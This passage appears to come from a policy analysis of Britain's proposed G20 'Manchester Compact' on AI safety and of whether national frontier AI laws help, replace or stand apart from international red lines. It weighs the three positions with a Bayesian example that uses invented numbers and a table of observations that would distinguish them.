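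Britain has set itself a similar deadline. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that the group's November summit will agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
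- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks would extend duties that California, Illinois and the EU already have in some form. The guardrail on human control is closer to a red line, especially since Burnham's main fear is that AI will soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. But a regulator couldn't tell whether a developer had crossed that line until someone defined how much human involvement is enough. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show whether Britain wants a measurable limit or a general principle.

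Burnham has also reversed the usual order, in which national law comes before international agreement. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive AI legislation. The government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, and ten days later Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for such a bill.

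This could be read as the replacement argument in reverse, with the prospect of an international agreement giving a government a reason to put off a national law. A more favourable reading is that Britain is following the order the Global Call's organisers proposed, in which states agree first and legislate afterwards. The danger is that Britain ends up with neither a binding agreement nor a national law. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so the Trump administration could block the Compact or insist on a non-binding version. But Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, which leaves room for a British law if the talks go badly.

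### Observations that would tell the positions apart

The November documents do little to settle the question, because most of their contents are about equally likely on each view. An observer who first gave the step, replacement and independence arguments a one-in-three chance each would hardly change those chances after reading the Paris declaration's clause on national authorities, since people on either side could have expected it.

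If a government refused a prohibition and cited its own frontier AI law, that would be much stronger evidence for the replacement argument than another general declaration. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of seeing such a refusal within five years is 40% if the replacement argument is right and 10% if either of the other two is. An observer who started out thinking the three arguments equally likely should, after seeing the refusal, give the replacement argument a probability of 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1), or two-thirds.

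Several other events would also help:

| Observation | Position it would favour | Where it might appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An international text adopts a limit on models that a national regulator first used | Step | The Manchester Compact, or a reply to Guterres's call |
| Developers that face a costly national duty lobby for the same duty abroad | Step | After a first large fine under the AI Act |
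| A government with a frontier AI law refuses a prohibition and cites that law | Replacement | EU governments, or the United States if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act |
| Campaigns for red lines lose support soon after a country passes a law | Replacement | Any country that legislates in 2027 |
| Rival states agree on military uses of AI while their rules for developers stay the same | Independence | Talks between the United States and China |

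The first observation would support the step argument only if the copied rule were a limit, because copying a reporting deadline would show only that national laws can lead to international reporting rules. The second would support it only if the duty were burdensome, since companies may endorse an easy one for their reputation. If developers facing a burdensome duty lobbied only to weaken it at home, that would count against the step argument.

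A General Assembly vote on a list of prohibitions would add data by letting observers compare countries that have frontier AI laws with countries that do not. But the comparison could easily mislead. A government that worries about AI is more likely both to pass a law and to vote for prohibitions, so the two would be correlated even if the law had no effect on the vote. EU members also share one law and often vote alike, so their 27 votes would not be 27 independent cases.

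Following one country before and after it legislates would avoid some of these problems. Britain is a good candidate because it is already campaigning for an international agreement and has no frontier AI law. If it passes such a law and then loses interest in the Compact, that will support the replacement argument. If its officials take the law's tests to the G20 and ask for a common limit, that will support the step argument. A change of prime minister in between could produce either result, so the reasons ministers give at the time will matter as much as the sequence of events.
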